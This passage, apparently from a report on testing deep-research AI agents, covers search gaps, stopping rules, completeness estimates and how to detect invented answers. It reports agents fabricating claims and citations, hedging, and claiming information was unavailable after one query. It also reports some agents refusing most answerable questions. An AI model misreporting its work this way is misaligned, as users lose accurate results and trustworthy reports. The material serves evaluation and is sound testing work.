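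Returning more search results was not enough either. On a larger set of 100 questions, with the model's wrong answer in the conversation, Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20. The agents retrieved 8.6 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer, but they did not open such documents more often. Accuracy changed by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

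An earlier answer in the conversation can also stop a model from using evidence it has. In a separate experiment without search, Nemotron answered 73% of questions correctly when it had documents containing the answer. Its accuracy fell to 57% when the conversation also included its own wrong answer, stated confidently, and to 40% when a user insisted on the wrong answer. Three other models' accuracy dropped by two percentage points or less when the conversation included their own confident wrong answer. When an agent that works over several turns ignores an item, testers should check whether that item contradicts something said earlier.

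These experiments also affect how to read Liu and colleagues' results. They label an error a retrieval gap if no document containing the answer appeared in the agent's search results, and a utilization gap if at least one did. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of their six agents, and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. But a document counts as retrieved even if the agent saw only its opening lines. Some utilization gaps are therefore cases where the agent didn't open the right page, which needs a different fix from misjudging a page it did read.

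Unfinished runs also distort the split. When Liu and colleagues counted only the runs in which Kimi K2.6 gave an answer, the share of retrieval gaps fell from 48% to 24%. When the model answered wrongly, it had usually already retrieved a document containing the correct answer, and more searching would have helped little in those cases.

### Supplying everything for a long question

On *BrowseComp-Plus*, a model that has the evidence usually gets the answer, but Wolfson and colleagues found that this isn't true for questions that depend on long lists. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B all the evidence for each *MONACO* question, up to 2,379 paragraphs and tables, and told the models it was relevant. In another test, they gave the models the top 20 results from a BM25 search of 80 million passages, tables and lists from Wikipedia.

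| What the model received | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 | Llama 3.1-405B recall | Llama 3.1-405B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.0% | 49.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| 20 search results | 34.9% | 37.3% | 33.3% | 35.1% |
| All the evidence | 56.1% | 58.7% | 56.6% | 58.8% |

Even when given all the evidence, both models missed more than 40% of the answers on average. Better search could not have recovered these answers, because the models already had the evidence they needed. Wolfson and colleagues conclude that combining so many facts is hard in itself. With no evidence, GPT-4o's F1 rose by 6 points when the prompt included worked examples that wrote out every intermediate answer. This was more than half of its gain from receiving all the evidence, so part of its difficulty came from how it worked through the questions.

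Both models did worse with the search results than with no documents, although the instructions told them to ignore irrelevant ones. Wolfson and colleagues describe this as a lack of robustness to poor search results. The small number of passages may also have contributed. The average question has evidence on 43 pages, so 20 passages often can't contain all of it, and a model that answers only from those passages will leave out items it would otherwise have remembered. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's recall fell by 12 points and its precision by 9. The test used a single round of keyword search, though, so it is weak evidence about agents that search repeatedly and read what they find.

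### Items lost in the final answer

An agent can also collect an item and then leave it out of its answer. *APTInvestBench* (2026) measures something similar for agents that investigate computer intrusions by querying security logs. It examines attacker actions that an agent's report supported with adequate records when the agent had full logs, but not when it had reduced ones. In one comparison across eleven models, the agents with reduced logs had still retrieved adequate records in 27% of these cases but failed to cite them. When the logs were reduced in a different way, the figure was 56%. These rates may not carry over to a research agent's list, which is simpler than a security report, but they are a good reason to compare the agent's notes with its answer before assuming that it never found an item.

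### Blaming the search or the reasoning

When GPT-4o was given the evidence in both tests, Liu and colleagues found that it answered 87.5% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly, while its F1 on *MONACO* was 58.7%. The two scores measure different things, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the model. A *BrowseComp-Plus* question usually needs about six documents and has one short answer, so the main difficulty is finding the evidence. A *MONACO* question often needs dozens of pages and a calculation using their contents, and a model can lose items at any step.

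When an agent misses a hidden fact, a tester should suspect the search first. On 366 questions, some of Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others didn't. The agents that retrieved one were right 74% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the answer is a long list, the tester needs to check both the search and how the agent uses the evidence it finds. Rerunning the question with all the evidence supplied gives a rough estimate of how many answers the agent would miss even if its search were perfect.

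The percentages themselves are a poor guide to current agents. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B are old, and the models that Pagadala and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested are small or inexpensive. The best agents of mid-2026 scored about 90% on BrowseComp with live web search, so they evidently overcome many of the search failures that limited GPT-5 to 70% on *BrowseComp-Plus*. A model that can handle more text at once may also score well above 59% on *MONACO* when given all the evidence.

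Liu and colleagues' results make it less likely that the importance of search is a quirk of old models. Their six agents included large models from 2026. When four of the six searched the live web, retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of the errors, based on a language model's judgment of whether the agents had found enough evidence. But agents with similar accuracy could fail for different reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 both answered about 69% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly, yet most of DeepSeek's errors were retrieval gaps and most of Kimi's were not. One agent may therefore need better search while another with the same score needs better reasoning, and testers can tell which only by tracing each agent's misses.

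## Deciding when a search is complete

If an agent searches for political parties led by women in Malta and finds none, there may be no such party, or the agent may need a better query. Since nothing on the web shows when a list is complete, the agent may stop too early or continue until it adds items that don't qualify.

### Stopping early and carrying on

One *DeepSearchQA* question asks which major US airports rose in the on-time arrival rankings between 2023 and 2024 and had an on-time rate within a set range. GPT-5 Pro stopped at an Excel file it could not open. Gupta and colleagues report that Google's agent encountered the same data but went on to other sources and found part of the answer. At least some of the information was therefore available elsewhere, so GPT-5 Pro stopped too soon.

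The opposite failure occurred on a question about botanists whose papers are in the Sherardian Library, excluding anyone who had been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right list but did not filter it correctly. Gupta and colleagues class this as a failure to stop, but stopping sooner would not have helped, because the agent still had to check each name. The agent that added Pluto to a complete list of planets is a simpler case.

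Searching can also make an agent less likely to conclude that a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), access to search raised models' accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0%, but made them 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones. Models searched repeatedly on questions that had no answer, and poor search results led to more searching. On a list question, an agent could keep searching in the same way to fill a single row and end up entering something that doesn't belong there.

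An agent can try to separate gaps that more searching could fill from those it couldn't before it stops. *VeriTrace* (2026) reproduces the log of an agent that attributed its remaining gaps to undisclosed or inaccessible information, judged that more searching would not help, and finished. The distinction is useful, but an agent can also say information is unavailable when it has searched poorly. The agent that gave up on African growth figures "after several attempts" had sent one query. A tester should therefore ask for the searches behind each gap as well as the agent's explanation.

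### How well models judge their own completeness

Most tests of research agents score the final answer, which makes it hard to separate poor searching from poor writing. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures searching alone. Each task uses one document, either a Wikipedia article (120 articles, averaging 46 passages) or a survey of machine learning research (80 surveys, averaging 103 passages). The agent sees the topic and the abstract, then writes up to 100 queries over ten rounds. Each query returns every passage in the document that is close enough to it in meaning. The number of passages is fixed, so the researchers know what share the agent has found.

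The best agents found 42.5% of the passages on Wikipedia and 29.2% in the surveys. All six models were small or are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents. The scores also depend on the threshold for a match, since a sensible query can fall just short of it.

Qwen3-235B's results depended heavily on what it saw between rounds. It found 27.5% of the Wikipedia passages when it saw its full search history, 41.0% when it saw only the distinct passages it had retrieved, and 57.6% when it saw the article's outline with the missing passages marked. A real user has no such outline, but a checklist of expected items can serve a similar purpose.

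Kim and colleagues did not let the agents decide when to stop. In a separate experiment, they gave each model a random selection of a document's passages and asked what share of the document it had. For four of the six models, the estimates were less accurate than repeating the average share every time. All six guessed too high when they had almost none of the document, the mistake most likely to make an agent stop early. Gemini 2.0 Flash often estimated in such cases that it had nearly all of it.

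The researchers then calibrated the estimates with a method called conformal prediction:

1. They collected each model's estimates on cases where they knew the true share.
2. They found the margin of error that covered 90% of those estimates.
3. They added that margin on either side of each new estimate.

The resulting ranges contained the true share about 90% of the time, as intended, but they were wide. On Wikipedia, the margin was 38 percentage points for the best model, GPT-oss-120b, and 74 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If GPT-oss-120b estimates that it has 80% of the passages, the true figure could be from 42% to 100%.

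Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop searching once the bottom of its estimated range for the share of passages found reaches the user's target. The margin is 38 points, so even an estimate of 100% puts the bottom of the range at only 62%. An agent following this rule could therefore never confirm that it had found 70% of the passages. Kim and colleagues call the calibrated estimates usable stopping signals, but the estimates are usable only for targets of 62% or lower.

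However, the models were given the passages and the abstract but not the search history, so their judgments could not account for whether recent queries had found anything new. The 90% guarantee also applies to random selections of passages, while a real agent tends to find the easy passages first. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the calibration would hold during a live search.

### What a larger search budget buys

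OpenRouter's August 2026 runs show how much lower agents score when a limit forces them to stop. OpenRouter sells the model and search access it tested, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The models again saw only search excerpts. The table gives the score at each limit, with the cost per question in brackets.

| Test and measure | Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
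|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSearchQA*, full matches | Claude Opus 5, Parallel | 34.8% ($0.12) | 58.0% ($0.74) | 77.0% ($3.32) |
| *DeepSearchQA*, full matches | GPT-5.6 Sol, Parallel | 42.7% ($0.14) | 59.4% ($0.39) | 73.6% ($1.17) |
| *WideSearch*, item F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 79.8% ($0.26) | 81.4% ($0.45) | 84.0% ($0.83) |
| *WideSearch*, complete tables | GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 13% (same runs) | 18% | 21% |

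More turns kept improving results, but each improvement cost more. For Opus 5, each additional list it got entirely right cost about $2.70 when going from one turn to five, and about $13.60 when going from five to 25. Sol led Opus 5 by 8 points with one turn but trailed it by 3 points with 25, so a score means little unless the tester also reports the search budget.

On *WideSearch*, Sol's item F1 rose by 4 points, while its share of complete tables rose by 8 percentage points. The later searches may have filled the last few gaps in nearly finished tables. But with 100 questions per run, a difference of eight tables could be partly due to chance.

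Testing an agent under a turn limit does not show whether it stops at the right time when it is free to choose. Sol probably often stopped before turn 25 on *DeepSearchQA*, because its cost only tripled between the last two columns while its turn limit rose fivefold. It still failed to give the exact list on about a quarter of the questions. A tester can find out how many of these failures came from stopping early by recording the number of turns used and separating the runs that reached the limit from those the agent ended itself.

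### Choosing among repeated runs

A user can run the agent several times instead of doing one long search. When Gupta and colleagues ran Google's agent repeatedly, its full-match rate rose from 67.2% with one run to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight.

The usefulness of this result depends on how Gupta and colleagues picked the best run, which they don't explain when they discuss the result. If they counted a question as solved when any of the eight answers matched the key, the 85.7% is a best-case figure, like Pass@4, that a user without the key could not expect to match. If they used a rule that doesn't need the key, such as taking the most common answer, a user could expect a similar gain.

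On the first reading, the runs also tended to fail on the same questions. If every question had the same 67.2% chance of success in each run, two runs together would have solved 89% of the questions, well above 74.5%. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues gave Kimi K2 128 attempts per question, it completed fewer than 20% of the tables even once.

Without an answer key, a user can still compare the lists from several runs. Combining all the lists recovers more answers but also keeps every run's mistakes. Keeping only the items that most runs found removes many of the mistakes, along with correct items that are hard to find. It is safer to combine the lists and check the items that only one or two runs found.

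### Working from a checklist

The most dependable stopping rule is available when someone else has already listed the candidates. For a question about EU countries, the agent can start with the 27 member states and give each one of three labels:

- **Found:** the agent has an answer and a source for it.
- **None exists:** a source shows that the country has nothing to list.
- **Unresolved:** the agent searched but found no evidence either way.

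The agent can stop when it has resolved every country, or when it runs out of budget and reports the ones it has not resolved. An empty search is not enough to rule a country out. The rule also doesn't cover candidates missing from the agent's list. An agent that worked through the European Institute for Gender Equality's list of major parties could label every party on it and still miss all the minor ones.

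It helps to decide what counts as a complete search before the search begins, because an agent that decides afterwards can choose a standard it has already met. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a research system in which each step starts with a statement of what evidence would be sufficient, and agents keep gathering evidence until they meet that standard.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a strict version of this idea on agents that use tools. The researchers planted faults in 288 records of agents' work, including records that covered only part of the task. A simple self-check wrongly accepted 252 of them as complete. A rule that required evidence of completion accepted none of the faulty records and passed all 36 sound ones. Without its coverage check, the rule accepted 36 faulty records. The rule's checks matched the kinds of fault the researchers had planted, so it would probably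 do worse on faults that nobody had anticipated.

### Stopping after searches that find nothing new

Without a list of candidates, people often stop when several searches in a row turn up nothing new. Researchers have tested a similar rule in systematic reviews, which aim to collect all the studies on a question. A database search may return thousands of records, and software puts the most promising first. Reviewers work down the list and may stop after a certain number of irrelevant records in a row.

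Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records is unreliable. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated screening on 21 sets of records. They found that stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row missed more than 5% of the relevant records in 39% of cases. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulations on five sets and found no cut-off that worked for all of them. The longest gap between two relevant records averaged 2% of the records in one set and 31% in another.

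Kempny and colleagues also describe a real review of how people enter organized crime groups. The review team screened 2,908 of 35,353 records and stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. They then checked the reference lists of the included studies and found relevant records among those they had excluded.

The rule could be even less reliable for an agent, which can produce many searches that find nothing new just by rewording one query. Only searches that take a different route should count, such as those that use another language, another kind of source, or a different description of the items. For the parties question, the agent could search by country, then by political family, then through election results. If all three routes turn up no new parties, that is better evidence that the list is complete than getting the same result from ten versions of "left-wing parties in Europe".

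### Sampling what the search left out

Recall targets have a long history in legal document review, where the parties to a case must find the relevant documents in large collections. Reviewers can check for omissions with an elusion test, in which they draw a random sample of the documents they left out and count how many are relevant.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen use the same idea as a stopping rule. The reviewers pause, screen a random sample of the remaining records, and stop if the result suggests that recall is unlikely to be below their target. In the simulations, this rule missed the 95% target in 3.3% of cases, but it saved 15% of the screening, compared with 41% for stopping after 50 irrelevant records. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends that anyone who stops early be able to say how confident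 they are that they reached a given recall.

Reaching that confidence takes a lot of screening when relevant items are rare. In one of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's sets, the simulated reviewer had found 45 of 47 relevant records, with 5,029 records left to screen. To show that recall had reached 95%, the reviewer had to rule out three or more relevant records among those left. That would take a sample of roughly 3,200 records, even if none of them were relevant.

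A random sample also covers only what the search returned. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found seven that should have been included. From this, the researchers estimated that they had kept 98.6% of the eligible papers their searches returned. They note that the estimate does not cover papers the searches missed.

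An agent on the open web has the same problem, because it cannot draw a random sample of pages it has never seen. It can sample the candidates it rejected, or choose ten countries at random and search each one again from scratch. If it finds new parties, the other countries probably have gaps too. Finding none is weaker evidence that the search is complete, because if ten of 45 countries had gaps, a random check of ten would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

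### Stopping once the answer is settled

A user who wants a conclusion may not need the full list. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested this idea on 135 results from reviews of diagnostic tests. One of their rules stops the search when the estimate of a test's accuracy is at least a margin of error away from the threshold that matters to the user. For false positive rates, the rule found only 31% of the relevant studies on average but led to the same decision as the full evidence 97% of the time. It required screening about 15% of the documents, compared with about half for a conventional rule that found 99.9% of the relevant studies.

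*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) extends the idea by weighing the cost of more screening against its value for the decision.

An agent could apply this to the parties question by stopping once the parties it hasn't found are unlikely to change which side has the larger share of women leaders. But the rule works only if the missing parties resemble the ones already found. In the earlier made-up example, an agent missed 15 small left-wing parties, more than half of them led by women, and reached the wrong conclusion. An agent should therefore look up some small parties in every region before treating the comparison as settled.

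### Estimating the total from two searches

Two separate searches can give an estimate of how many items both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one search finds 40 items, another finds 30, and 24 items are on both lists:

- Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50
- Found so far = 40 + 30 − 24 = 46
- Estimated still missing = 50 − 46 = 4

The second search found 24 of the first search's 40 items, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the items that exist, its 30 items imply a total of 30/0.6, or 50. The two searches together found 46 distinct items, so the estimated recall of the combined list is 46/50, or 92%.

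This assumes that finding an item in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two searches through the same engine usually violate that assumption, because the engine ranks the same well-known pages first. Suppose there are 80 items, but the engine ranks the pages containing 30 of them too low for either search to reach. The two searches could still find 40 and 30 of the other 50, with 24 in common. The estimate would again be 50, but the combined list would have only 46 of the 80 items, a recall of 58%.

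Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that the estimate still gives a lower limit on the number of missing items if items that the first search finds are at least as likely as others to turn up in the second. The limit is the product of the two unshared counts divided by the shared count. Here that is 16 × 6 / 24, or 4, so recall is at most 92%. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a large one does not prove that the list is complete.

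The number of items that only one search found, divided by the number of searches so far, limits how many new items another search of the same kind can add. In the example, 22 items appear on only one of the two lists, so a third similar search should add no more than about 11. The limit does not apply to a search through a different engine or in another language, which might find far more.

Two searches are more independent if they use different engines, languages and types of source, and if the second agent does not see the first agent's list. But if the searches are too different, such as when one covers mostly French sources and the other mostly German ones, they will share few items and the estimated total will be too high. In that case, it is better to run two searches for each country and estimate each country's total separately.

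Wrong items also push the estimate up, because two searches rarely make the same mistakes. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links within a computer-checked proof, calculates that if one list is complete and correct but only 80% of the items on the other are right, the estimated total is 25% too high. The user should check the items and merge different names for the same thing before counting the overlap.

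With more than two searches, the estimated number of missing articles depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a systematic review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

Language models may not do the calculation at all. In a test in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent had instructions to use capture-recapture to estimate how many valuable documents several sources held. It named the method but never ran it, and put one source's total at 100. A related formula uses the number of documents seen exactly once and exactly twice:

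- Estimated total = 391 found + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

Most of the documents had turned up only once, which suggests that many more had not been found. A tester who wants to estimate completeness should use a program to calculate it from the search logs instead of asking the agent for a number.

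## Sorting extra answers and finding the invented ones

An answer that isn't in the answer key may be invented, but it may also be correct, out of date, or real but outside the question's criteria. A grader can check independent sources to see whether the answer belongs on the list, and read the agent's trajectory to see whether the agent found any support for it.

### Seven kinds of extra answer

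| Kind | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A correct item the key lacks | A small left-wing party that the key's makers overlooked | Does an independent source show that it meets every condition in the question? |
| A duplicate under another name | "Alliance 90/The Greens" and "Bündnis 90/Die Grünen" as two German parties | Do both entries have the same website, founding date or official number? |
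| A real item that fails a condition | A former Sherardian Professor on the list of botanists that should exclude holders of that post | Does a source confirm each condition separately? |
| An outdated fact | Pluto as a planet, from a 1990s page | Was it true when the source appeared, but not on the date the question sets? |
| A hedge | "Brazil and Italy" as the winner of the 1994 World Cup | Can all the answers be right at once? |
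| An estimate presented as data | A freight total that the agent approximated | Is the figure on a page the agent retrieved, or do figures there add up to it? |
| An item or source that does not exist | The "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" | Does any register or catalog of such things list it? |

It saves work to check extra answers in this order:

1. Merge duplicates. An item that the key lists under another name isn't extra at all. Gupta and colleagues report that agents often failed to merge duplicates, which lowered their precision.
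2. Confirm that each remaining item exists.
3. Check each of the question's conditions, as of the date the question sets. An item that passes them all belongs in the key.
4. Search the trajectory for evidence that the item qualifies. If no page or excerpt the agent received provides any, the agent invented the answer.

The last step applies to every kind of extra answer. In the earlier example about Maine's neighbors, Vermont is both a real item that fails the condition and an invention.

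*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes one question that produced two kinds of error. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which exists but has different initials, and the Post Graduate Guidance Bureau, which does not exist.

Proving that something doesn't exist takes more than one failed search. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, needed questions about nonexistent papers and court cases. Each invented title had to differ by more than a few letters from every title in four large catalogs, and a second check removed titles too close in meaning to a real one. A tester can run a similar check against an official register of parties or companies. Where no such register exists, "not found" is a safer label than "does not exist".

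Hedges are easy to spot when a question has one answer. Gupta and colleagues explain "Brazil and Italy" as a way to avoid choosing between the winner and the runner-up, and "Canberra or Sydney" as adding the more famous city to the right one. In a list, a hedge looks like any other item, so the tester has to check the agent's notes for doubts that the final answer leaves out. Scoring by F1 can encourage hedging.

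Estimates can be harder to classify. The earlier EU freight question was which country without a Mediterranean coast moved the least freight in 2022 by air, sea, inland waterways, rail and road combined. The figures had to come from Eurostat, and only countries that used all five counted. Google's agent ranked the candidates by approximate figures and disclosed this by mentioning a "Total Estimated Tonnage" in its response. But its answer was a country's name, so a tester or user who looked only at the name would not see that it rested on an estimate. If the agent had labeled the same number "Eurostat, 2022", it would have invented a statistic.

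### Right answers that the agent invented

Many of an agent's invented answers can go unnoticed because they happen to be right. Suppose an agent can't find the leaders of 20 political parties, fills them in from memory, and gets 14 right. The trajectory shows that all 20 answers were invented, but scoring only the final list counts six errors and gives the agent credit for the other 14. The user has no more reason to trust those 14 than the six that were wrong.

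Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. To estimate how often an agent invents answers, a tester should therefore take a random sample of all its answers, including the correct ones, and try to trace each to a page or excerpt in the trajectory. If the trajectory is incomplete, the tester can conclude only that the recorded evidence doesn't support an untraced answer.

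### A false figure from true facts

As in the earlier comparison of party leaders, an agent that misses some answers can report a false figure even if every fact it found is true. Suppose a user asks what share of a 20-member committee has a medical degree. Nine members do, so the answer is 45%. The agent finds only 10 members, 6 of whom have the degree, and reports 60%. It found 6 of the 9 members with the degree but only 4 of the 11 without it, perhaps because doctors have fuller profiles online.

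Whether this counts as fabrication depends on what the agent claimed and what it had read:

- If it wrote "6 of the 10 members I found", the statement is true and the evidence supports it.
- If a page wrongly presented those 10 as the whole committee, the figure is an error with a source, like Pluto.
- If it never checked the committee's size, it had no basis for presenting 60% as the share of the whole committee.
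- If it had read that the committee has 20 members, the claim also ignores evidence it had.

In the last two cases, the agent invented the claim that its list was complete. The tester should record that claim separately from the 10 missed members, because an agent could fix it without finding anyone else. Knowing that the committee has 20 members, it could report that between 6 and 16 of them (30% to 80%) have the degree, a wide range that includes the right answer.

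### Checking claims along the way

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for unsupported claims throughout the trajectory instead of only in the final answer. They call the errors hallucinations, a word that many researchers reserve for confident false statements, and sort them into four categories whose initials spell PING:

- Propagation: the agent bases a later step on something it made up earlier.
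- Intent: the agent neglects one of the user's conditions, such as "full-time" in a job search, or does something that the user didn't ask for.
- Noise-induced: the agent retrieves relevant evidence but passes over it.
- Grounding: the agent makes a claim that nothing it retrieved supports (fabrication), or cites a page that doesn't support the claim (misattribution).

Of these, fabrication is closest to an invented answer. Neglecting a condition more often leads the agent to include real items that don't qualify, and overlooking evidence can make it miss answers.

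The checking method has five steps:

1. Software and a language model divide the trajectory into rounds of planning, searching and summarizing. They then split the question into separate conditions, the plans into single actions, and the summaries and final report into single claims.
2. For each claim, a search program selects the five most relevant passages. It looks in the cited pages if the claim is in the final report, and in everything the agent retrieved if the claim comes earlier.
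3. A small model judges whether a passage implies the claim. If it is more than 99% confident, the claim passes. Otherwise, a larger language model decides.
4. Claims that fail get another check. A cited claim counts as misattributed if another retrieved page supports it, and as fabricated if none does. A claim in the agent's notes can still pass if it follows reasonably from earlier supported claims.
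5. A language model compares each planned action with the question and with earlier findings, to catch actions that go off course or build on a fabrication. A further check lists the conditions that no action addressed.

The claim checker was right 95.2% of the time on a standard test based on Wikipedia and 87.3% on one based on scientific abstracts. Two annotators reviewed about 8,800 actions and claims in 20 trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues used their corrections to revise the instructions. Discrepancies fell from 71% of items in the first round to 4% in the third. But the rounds appear to have used the same 20 trajectories, so the method may make more mistakes on new ones.

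The checker is likely to misjudge figures that an agent calculates. No page states that 60% of the committee has a medical degree, so the checker would probably call that claim a fabrication if it appeared in a final report. It might also call a correct figure of 45% a fabrication, even if the agent had worked it out from 20 separate profiles. A tester should check such figures by redoing the calculation, not by looking for the result on a page.

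### Results for six agents

Zhan and colleagues built their test, DeepHalluBench, to provoke errors. They ran two open-source agents on 322 questions from existing tests and kept the 75 that produced the most hallucinations by their own measure. They then made 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail in answerable ones. In one, they changed a footballer's star sign from Taurus to Scorpio. Half of the 100 questions ask for a short answer and half for a report or other long response.

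The table gives the main results for six companies' research agents. The underuse score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent ignored the most valuable evidence throughout.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected conditions | Underuse of evidence | Actions built on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.28 | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.31 | 0.6% |
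| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.39 | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.24 | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | 0.48 | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.10 | 0.9% |

The four agents at the top of the table have almost the same combined rate of fabricated and misattributed claims, 22% to 23%, but in different proportions. OpenAI's agent made up more claims and cited more accurately, while Salesforce's made up relatively few but often cited the wrong page. A tester who only checked whether the cited page supports each claim would rank Salesforce's agent last, even though other pages it had retrieved supported many of the claims it cited wrongly.

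These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers chose the questions using the same checking method, so they probably also favored questions on which it produces false alarms. The comparison between agents is more informative than the percentages, though even the ranking could change with other questions.

The short-answer questions show how often each agent responded that it had no answer. The figures for refusing answerable questions come from subtraction. They are approximate because the researchers ran each question twice and counted it as correct if either run was correct.

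| Agent | Correct, when an answer existed | Refused, when an answer existed | Refused, when none existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 16% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Grok | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce's agent has the best score on the unanswerable questions, but it refused answerable ones just as often, so it was cautious with both kinds. Zhan and colleagues say that only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents could tell the two kinds apart. But by this calculation, Perplexity's agent refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, while Qwen's and OpenAI's refused unanswerable ones more often. Each column covers only 25 questions, so a difference of 12 points is three questions.

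An agent can also answer an unanswerable question without inventing anything. For example, an agent that names the footballer born under Taurus has named a real person who fails one condition. The published totals don't separate such answers from made-up ones.

### Filling gaps from memory

The simplest explanation for an invented answer is that the agent couldn't find something and the model supplied it from memory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses a mathematical argument to explain why memory is unreliable for obscure facts. It compares producing true statements with an easier task, sorting a half-and-half mix of true and plausible false ones. For a model that has learned only to imitate a large body of text, it proves that, approximately:

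- Error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting them

The exact formula subtracts two terms, which are small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If the model can only guess when sorting statements on a subject, it gets half of them wrong, and nearly everything it produces on that subject will be false.

Birthdays are a good example, because nothing else about a person predicts the date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who is one of them, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

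The facts an agent can't find on the web are often obscure, so the model is likely filling gaps where its memory is weakest. The tester can see this in the trajectory when a name or number appears in the agent's notes or answer but not in any earlier page or excerpt.

### Knowing the facts but answering wrongly

Missing knowledge doesn't explain every error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models sometimes know the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. Each of their 2,925 main questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. The model must choose between the two names without searching. They also asked the model about the deciding fact separately for each person.

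Models from four companies, each at two reasoning settings, chose the wrong scientist on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions. In 36% to 80% of these errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and in at most 5.5% it had answered both wrongly. Knowing both facts still helped. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 19% of the questions when it knew both and on 40% when it didn't.

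Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association can override the detail that should decide the answer. In their example, a model choosing between Einstein and Fermi might pick Einstein even though the description is of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. A simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors, since the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. The researchers couldn't see the models' training data, so they can't confirm that frequent associations in it caused the errors.

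When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst was wrong only 3.4% of the time. This suggests that keeping the relevant facts in a research agent's prompt helps even when the model already knows them. But two short profiles are much easier to compare than the dozens of pages behind a *MONACO* question, where models given all the evidence still made many errors. The study also didn't test whether models invent answers to open-ended questions, since the model only had to choose between two real people.

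The experiment also shows that these errors are hard to detect without evidence. Hu and colleagues tested methods that look for signs of uncertainty in a small Llama model's internal activity or in disagreement among its repeated answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these methods scored 0.53 to 0.66, while a checker that compared the answer with both profiles scored 0.99. Asking an agent how sure it is, or running it again to see whether the answer changes, is therefore a poor substitute for checking the sources.

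### Failed tools and compulsory answers

When a tool fails, an agent may leave out the missing information or invent it. GPT-5 Pro stopped when it couldn't open the Excel file, which was an omission, while Google's agent estimated the freight figures it couldn't find. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar split on short-answer questions, in runs with no detected error before the final answer. Salesforce's agent tended to refuse to answer, while the commercial agents often made something up. To find inventions that follow a tool failure, a tester can check whether the last tool result before an unsupported item was empty or an error message.

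The requested format can add to the pressure. A table seems to require a value in every cell, and a prompt that asks for ten examples seems to require all ten. Some evidence comes from a related task, in which Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 versions of models with downloadable weights. Some were base models, which had only learned to imitate text. Others had also been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

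Asking for citations raised the rate of made-up ones by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The gap between the two requests was 28.4 points in a corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one planned beforehand. Even when the instructions allowed the models to decline, they almost never did. These models were fairly small, and they were asked for citations rather than table cells, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a research agent. A tester can measure the effect in an agent by running the same question twice, once with permission to write "not found" in any cell. If unsupported values consistently disappear when the agent has that permission, the table format was probably prompting them.

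### Errors carried forward

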